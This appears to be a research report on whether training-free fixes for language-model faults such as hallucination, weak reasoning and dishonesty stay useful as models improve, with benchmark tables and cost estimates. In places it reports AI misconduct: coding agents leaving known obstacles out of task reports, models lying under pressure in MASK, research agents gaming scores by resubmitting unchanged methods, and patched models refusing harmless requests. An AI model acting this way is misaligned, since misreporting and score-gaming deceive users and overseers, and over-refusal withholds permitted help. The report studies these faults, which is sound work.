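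The bound applies to any training algorithm, so it also holds for a larger network trained on the same text. But it assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its statements are true. Pretraining leaves base models roughly calibrated. A post-trained model needn't be, and it can avoid the errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else. More training data or a web search can supply some missing answers, but other questions have no answer that anyone could find.

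The SimpleQA results show that accuracy alone doesn't reveal how often a model gives wrong answers. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro was right almost twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 (71% against 37%), but they were wrong about equally often (28% and 30%) because Gemini hardly ever abstained. GPT-5 was both right and wrong more often than Claude. The experiment used default settings and wasn't designed to rank the models.

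The same is true of an older pair of OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. When the prompt stated how the test would be scored, GPT-5-mini also became more accurate than o4-mini.

Differences this large persisted into 2026. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Newer models have since replaced all three.

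These rates cover only the questions a model didn't get right, and measure how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5's rate therefore doesn't mean that 86% of its answers were false. Live in the Future divides the rate by an accuracy of 57% and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. But at that accuracy, GPT-5.5 would have answered 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%), or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The 57% is also doubtful, because the site lists the same accuracy for all three models.

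### Unreported obstacles in Codex

The strongest recent example of an instruction that works on a frontier model involves how the model reports its work, rather than how it answers factual questions. A coding agent may find that a file it needs is missing, work around the problem, and then report the task as finished without mentioning the missing file. This misleads the user even if every sentence in the report is true.

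GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the system card's highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that this happened in two tests, and that instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A change of wording therefore recovered at least part of what a newer and more capable model had lost.

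An instruction might work better here than on SimpleQA because an agent that has just failed to open a file has evidence of the failure in its own record of the task. It only has to report something it has already seen, rather than estimate whether a half-remembered fact is true. Strong models are good at following instructions about what to report.

The result comes from the company that built both the model and the tests, and it covers one product. Outside researchers could run the same tasks with and without the instructions and compare the reports. They would also need to count how often the instructions lead the model to report obstacles that didn't exist or didn't matter, since users soon stop reading warnings that appear in every report.

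## Do later models learn in training what the fixes supplied?

A fix becomes redundant if training teaches the model to do the same thing without it, as happened with step-by-step prompts. If this is the usual reason fixes fade, a fix should help a base model more than it helps the same model after further training. A falling gain doesn't prove that the model learned the fix in training, because gains can also fall when a strong model has few errors left on the test, or when the fix never worked the way its inventors thought.

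### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The most common method in published research is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to a problem, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Each solution then gets a score:

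score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and those in solutions with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a model writes out its steps in three of eight attempts and answers immediately in the other five. Two of the three worked solutions are right, but only one of the five quick answers is. Right answers score +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77, so the worked solutions average +0.60 and the quick answers −0.36. Training therefore makes written steps more common, even though the program checks only the final answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 learned to check its own work even though it was rewarded only for right answers and the required format.

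*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that if all eight attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can make a right solution more common only if the model occasionally finds it. This is why researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word "sharpening" for any process that shifts probability towards the responses a model is already most certain of. A simple way to do this is to raise each probability to a power and rescale the results to add up to one. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by the total of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With the fourth power, the most likely answer's probability rises to about 0.87.

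Voting has a similar effect. A vote over five answers would select the most likely answer 61% of the time, and with enough votes it would almost always do so. But if the right answer is the one with a probability of 0.3, both sharpening and voting make it less likely. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would make it more likely, because the key supplies information that the model's probabilities don't contain.

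Sharpening can also favour a different answer from voting, because a vote counts final answers while sharpening can apply to whole solutions. Suppose a model starts with step X 40% of the time and step Y 60% of the time. X leads to one solution, while Y leads to three equally likely solutions that share a different final answer. Voting favours Y's answer. So does a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities one token at a time and raises Y's share to 69%. But squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 for X's solution and 0.04 for each of Y's, which raises X's share to 57%.

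### The majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used voting to train models without an answer key. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each test question and treats the most common one as correct. It then trains the model with GRPO on 32 of the samples, rewarding those that match that answer. The table shows single-answer accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's own questions.

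| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| 8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

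Training raised accuracy above what voting had achieved with the original model. After training, a 1.5B model's single answers on AMC were over 20 points more accurate than a vote over 16 of its answers had been before. Voting over the trained models' answers raised accuracy further, so models that had learned from the vote still benefited from voting.

Some of the gain probably came from better formatting and stopping on time. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 25.9% on MATH-500's easiest problems, 36.3% on problems of middling difficulty and 22.3% on the hardest. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain why it did worse on the easiest problems than on the middling ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right.

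The vote can be a useful reward even when it is wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the vote was initially right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer, so they got a reward of zero, just as they would have with a real answer key. This depends on wrong answers differing from one another, and Althoubi found that reasoning makes them coincide more often. When a wrong answer is popular, training rewards it and its share of the vote grows. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking answers with outside tools.

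### Giving the base model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning solve problems that their base models can't. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts was right. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B at several stages of GRPO training. Omni-MATH is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 821 of them were kept out of training for the test.

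| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training almost tripled single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. In another pair of models, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The pattern was similar in coding and in problems with images.

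Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. But requiring only one success in 256 attempts is a lenient standard. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have at least one success 92% of the time, and would be of little use to someone who couldn't recognise the right solution.

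Yue and colleagues showed that the base model could already reach most of the right solutions, but not that it favoured them. Testing whether sharpening alone could replace training requires sharpening the base model without an answer key.

### Sampling instead of training

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of the probability the model gives them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version using a rule based on its own probabilities, which usually favours the more probable version. The method makes ten of these attempts before writing the next block, and generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The comparison models had GRPO training only on mathematics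 problems, whereas HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
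| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but low temperature alone recovered 67% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning on these models was therefore a reduction in randomness, which lowering the temperature achieves without extra computation.

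Two replies from October 2026 limit what one can conclude from this. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers don't reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A simpler method, which generates several solutions in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones, achieved most of the same gains. When they trained a model to match the target distribution much more closely, the gains over low-temperature sampling were inconsistent.

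Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer base models and harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while GRPO scored about 13 points higher. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and more of its responses ended in repetition or lacked a final answer. Sharpening therefore can't explain most of the improvement from training in these models.

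Zhang and colleagues then looked for what training had added. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but wherever the base model and its trained version favored different tokens, they inserted the trained version's.

| How the solution was written | Accuracy | Share of training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
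| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

A training-free fix, making the base model begin with one particular word, supplied over a third of what reinforcement learning had added. But that word was found by studying the trained model, which consistently opens its solutions with it. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later replacements. The experiment also can't show that the base model could identify the right choices itself, since the trained model supplied them.

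### Can training add new abilities?

Later work suggests that Yue and colleagues' pattern is common but not universal. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to training for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score but can make the model's solutions less varied. In their runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

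Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult tests. Wrong answers in this study received a reward of −1, so the model could learn from a group of failures by making them less likely.

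The effect also depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and tested it on other tasks. The share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task it rarely solved before training, but usually fell on mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the base model. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

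Stronger evidence comes from problems that combine skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to write programs that simulate moving objects solved 60–70% of tasks with unfamiliar combinations of features, up from almost none, but it still failed on new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left accuracy near zero on mathematics problems that required a new strategy. Current training therefore seems able to teach models to combine known skills, but there is much less evidence that it teaches them new skills.

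### Testing the absorption hypothesis

The simplest test is to apply the same fix to a base model and to a model trained from it. The results earlier in this report are mixed.

| Fix and test | Points gained, base model | Points gained, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| DoLa, Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 3.9 | −3.1 |
| Vote over 20 answers, Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 8.0 | 12.1 |
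| "Let's think step by step", 175B GPT-3, MultiArith | 15.7 | 61.0 |

The two contrastive methods fit the prediction, but voting and the step-by-step prompt contradict it. The prompt became redundant only with later training. The prediction seems to hold for power sampling. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Power Sampling* that a faster version of the method still helped a model trained with GRPO, but less than it helped models without that training.

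A smaller gain from a fix after training isn't enough to show that the model learned what the fix supplied. If it did, it should do about as well without the fix as the base model does with it. Reasoning models pass this test for step-by-step prompts. Llama 2 fails it for contrastive decoding, where the 70B base model scored 63.9% with the fix and the chat model scored 51.9% without it. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that post-training stopped the fix from working without correcting the errors the fix had corrected.

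Models are also unlikely to learn what a fix supplied if the training reward doesn't measure its benefit. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, just as ordinary test scores do, so prompts that discourage guessing can still help reasoning models, as Kalai and colleagues found. The hypothesis therefore explains what happened to fixes for reasoning much better than what happened to fixes for hallucination.

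### When a fix becomes a training method

The developers of a fix can deliberately turn it into a training method. Wang and colleagues suggested this for voting in 2022, and Zuo and colleagues' method is a version of that idea. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate the output of power sampling, so that the model no longer has to generate the extra tokens when it is used.

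Training saves money only if the model answers enough questions. Power sampling adds the cost of 7.8 ordinary answers to each question. If training costs as much as a million ordinary answers, it becomes cheaper than sampling after about 128,000 questions. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a researcher with a few thousand questions would spend less by keeping the sampler.

When later models learn in training what a fix supplied, nobody needs to apply the fix to them, but its idea has succeeded. Measuring only the gain on the latest models would count such a fix as a failure. A fix deserves credit for this success only if training drew on it or reproduced its effect. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made step-by-step prompts redundant by reproducing what they did, but nothing similar is known to have happened with DoLa.

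Training a fix into a model can also have drawbacks. A user can turn off voting for the kinds of question where it gives bad results, but a model trained on the winners of its own votes will keep repeating a wrong answer that won. Training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. With 256 attempts at each AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 61.4%, while the base model with a few borrowed tokens solved 67.5%.

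## Should safety research invest in fixes of this kind?

If ordinary training will soon do what a fix does, as happened with step-by-step prompts, research on the fix helps only for the months until then. Those months of benefit can still justify the money, and some faults show little sign of going away with ordinary training. Whether to invest therefore depends on the fault as well as the fix.

### The bitter lesson

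The case against such fixes starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation beat all others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the system. That helps in the short term, but far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the methods that win.

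This describes some training-free fixes well. DoLa assumes that facts emerge in a particular way across a model's layers, and it stopped helping on newer models that didn't fit that assumption. Learning overtook the step-by-step prompt. But voting, a crude kind of search, has lasted better than either.

*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay that builds on Sutton's argument, proposes that safety methods should improve with more computation and should approach a safe result as computation becomes unlimited. Voting meets only the first condition. With unlimited votes, the output is the model's most common answer, whether or not it is true. Checking answers by running code or consulting a reliable document comes closer to meeting the second, because the result comes from outside the model.

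### Which safety scores rise with capability

Sutton was writing about how to make AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied his argument to safety by measuring which safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable in general. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and added the results up with weights. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. That one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

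ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose a safety test ranks five models in order of capability, except that the third and fourth change places. Then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If the safety ranking reversed the capability order, the correlation would be −100%.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
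|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Questions used in research on supervising strong models | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA scores correlated more strongly with general capability than ordinary capability benchmarks typically do with each other (67.5% on average). Their correlation with training compute was 83.1%.

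*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, advises funders to leave properties that rise with capability to the people who build more capable models, and to spend on problems that will persist. It adds that safety may have only a small compute budget once AI automates AI research, and that using that budget on work that makes models smarter but is labelled safety would be a mistake.

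That is a problem for layer contrast, because TruthfulQA was the main benchmark used to demonstrate DoLa and several of its successors. A fix that raises the score may only achieve early what the next model would have achieved anyway. But the correlation doesn't show whether a fix adds anything to a given model, which can only be tested by running the model with and without it.

A commenter on the summary objected that more capable models are also newer and may have had more safety work, so the correlation could come from that work rather than from capability. This can't fully explain the TruthfulQA result, because the correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have had no post-training. The team concedes that correlations can change. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale when models were weaker, and the team thinks sycophancy could also become more correlated. A low correlation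 today is therefore only modest evidence that a problem will last as models scale.

The results also depend on the choice of score, most clearly for calibration. Suppose one model gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better only because it gets more answers right. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a score that isolates calibration.

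Scaling thus seems to do little to help models recognize when an answer is doubtful, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that larger models were hardly better at declining unanswerable questions. The bitter lesson is a strong argument against funding new ways to make models reason better, but a much weaker one against funding prompts and checks that stop them from guessing.

### Does a patch hide the fault?

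Another objection is that a patch reduces visible errors without removing their cause, so people stop looking for the cause. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) raise a version of this objection about honesty, which they separate from accuracy. They define a model as inaccurate if it believes something false, and as lying if it says something it doesn't believe. Across 27 models, their measure of accuracy correlated positively with training compute (87.3%), while their measure of honesty correlated negatively (−59.9%).

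The honesty trend is in dispute. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so an evasive reply counts in the model's favour. A critical post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, calls that measure problematic. A forum summary of the benchmark, *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, reports that other versions of the score give slightly weaker but still negative correlations.

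Ren and colleagues also tried a training-free fix, starting the prompt with an instruction to be honest and truthful. This raised the honesty score by 12.2 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.8 on the 13B version. A method that trained small additions to the weights raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, so the prompt did better only on the smaller model. Two model sizes are too few to show a trend. They object to the prompt because they think models should be honest by default, without each developer having to write instructions for it.

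Anyone can remove a prompt and test the model without it, but testing a retrained model's earlier behavior requires the earlier weights. A developer who publishes error rates with and without the fix lets readers see how often the underlying model still makes mistakes.

### Fixes as instruments

The MASK benchmark itself uses prompts to find out what a model believes. Ren and colleagues ask the model about a fact three times in neutral wording, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure, for example by having it write publicity for a company with something to conceal, and check whether its statement contradicts that belief. The automatic labels matched hand-assigned labels in 86.4% of a 150-example sample.

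Checking whether a model's answers agree is better suited to measuring honesty than to catching hallucinations. A hallucination detector that relies on agreement misses a wrong answer the model gives every time, but MASK treats that answer as a false belief and tests whether the model sticks to it. Larger models also pass the consistency checks more often, so the method can be used on more questions. Research on fixes can be useful in this way even if nobody deploys them.

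### Protection for models already in use

People keep using a model for months or years after someone finds a fault in it. The developer of a commercial model can change its instructions at once, as OpenAI did in Codex, and retrain later. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. For someone running one of those copies, it doesn't matter whether a fix will work on next year's models.

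A fix still has to work on the model in question, and DoLa's results on the small Llama 3 models show that fixes don't always work on small models. It also has to be affordable to run, which favours adding an instruction to the prompt over taking a vote among many sampled answers.

Some researchers argue for safeguards outside the model in case its training has failed. *The Sweet Lesson* describes two such programmes. In AI control, one team designs a protocol for containing a model while another tries to defeat it. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" would act as a guardrail, and its estimates of the risk of catastrophe would become more reliable the longer it computes. Neither is a decoding method, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards that need fewer resources. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens with the related claim that safety "will not be solved on its own".

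Layering checks is worthwhile only if they miss different errors. If two checks each catch 60% of errors independently, 16% get through both. If the second catches only errors the first already caught, 40% still get through. Voting and agreement-based detection catch nearly the same errors, so combining them adds little.

### When AI agents write the patches

Training-free fixes became popular partly because training was expensive and needed experts, but that advantage is shrinking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to retrain small open models to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on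 one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again.

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of headroom it captured on three to five benchmarks, so that it had to improve all of them. Capturing 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. According to an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods captured 82% of the headroom for deception in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 40% for hallucination in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 39% for concealed uncertainty in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

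The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding graphics processors, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, put the full cost of a similar project at about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the five agents would cost about $5,300. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe another agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures with little human help.

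These patches change the model's weights, so they are an alternative to training-free fixes. Once trained, a patch adds little or no computation to each answer, which is hard for a twenty-answer vote to match. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, so prompts and voting remain useful there. Agents could presumably also search for better prompts and decoding rules, but Chen and colleagues' system accepted only retrained models.

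Much less is known about large models. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters. Separate searches on a 32-billion- and a 72-billion-parameter model also made progress, though on a different list of ten problems. In the test closest to a commercial product, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of these gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how developers build strong models.

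Wen and colleagues' experience is a warning that a promising idea may not carry over to a production model. Their agents searched for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects its own adaptation of the idea was at fault.

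Cheap patches also make the hidden-fault problem worse. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single jailbreak benchmark (a test of whether users can trick a model into harmful replies), the winning methods scored well on it but on average barely changed results on three others. On two of the benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains often made the model refuse harmless requests. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit. Funding good tests may therefore be more useful than funding another patch.

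### What a short-lived fix is worth

A rough estimate of a fix's value is

value = harm avoided per month × months before the fix stops working − cost

A fix counts as no longer working here when it fails or when people move to a model that doesn't need it. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Development costs $100,000 in one column and $5,000 in the other, and the $5,000 figure is near the estimate for a team of agents.

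| Fix | Harm avoided per month | Months | Value at $100,000 | Value at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, short life | $50,000 | 6 | $200,000 | $295,000 |
| Small gain, long life | $8,000 | 60 | $380,000 | $475,000 |
| Small gain, short life | $8,000 | 6 | −$52,000 | $43,000 |

The small gain that lasts five years is worth more than the large one that lasts six months, which would have to avoid ten times as much harm per month to match it. But even the small, short-lived fix is worthwhile when it costs little to develop.

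Delay hurts short-lived fixes most. If development takes four of the six months that the large-gain fix lasts, the fix has only two months to earn back its $100,000 cost, and its net value drops to zero. The same delay lowers the long-lived fix's value by $32,000. Agents that finish development in two days therefore save money by avoiding this delay as well as by charging low fees.

A fix's net monthly benefit is the value of the harm it avoids minus what it costs to run. If a vote avoids $50,000 of harm a month but uses $60,000 of computation in that time, it loses money however long it keeps working.

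The table also assumes that the gains are real. If there is only an even chance that the large gain is real, its expected value at the higher cost falls from $200,000 to $50,000. If a $10,000 trial with proper controls could settle the question before the funder commits the rest, the expected value would be $90,000 (half of $200,000, minus $10,000). It usually makes sense to pay for the trial first.

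### What a funder could ask for

A convincing trial would test the fix on at least twelve models: three sizes from each of two generations, each as a base model and after post-training. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 would be suitable, and Qwen3's reasoning mode would also allow a comparison with and without reasoning on the same weights. Shi and colleagues' Llama 2 tests came close to this design but covered only one generation. The trial should also compare the fix with retraining that takes little compute, and include controls that show whether any gain comes from the proposed mechanism or from less randomness or more tuning.

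Before the trial starts, the applicant and the funder should agree on a result that would end the project. For example, they could stop if the 95% confidence interval for the gain on the largest, newest post-trained model lies entirely below 2 points.

Such a rule works only if the test has enough questions. Suppose the fix changes whether the answer is right on one question in ten. With 2,000 questions, the interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the measured gain, so a gain of half a point would end the project. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, it extends about 4.4 points, so the project would continue even if the measured gain were zero.

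The agreement should also set the number of runs. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing the score, and nobody could edit the description afterwards. Even so, they caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.
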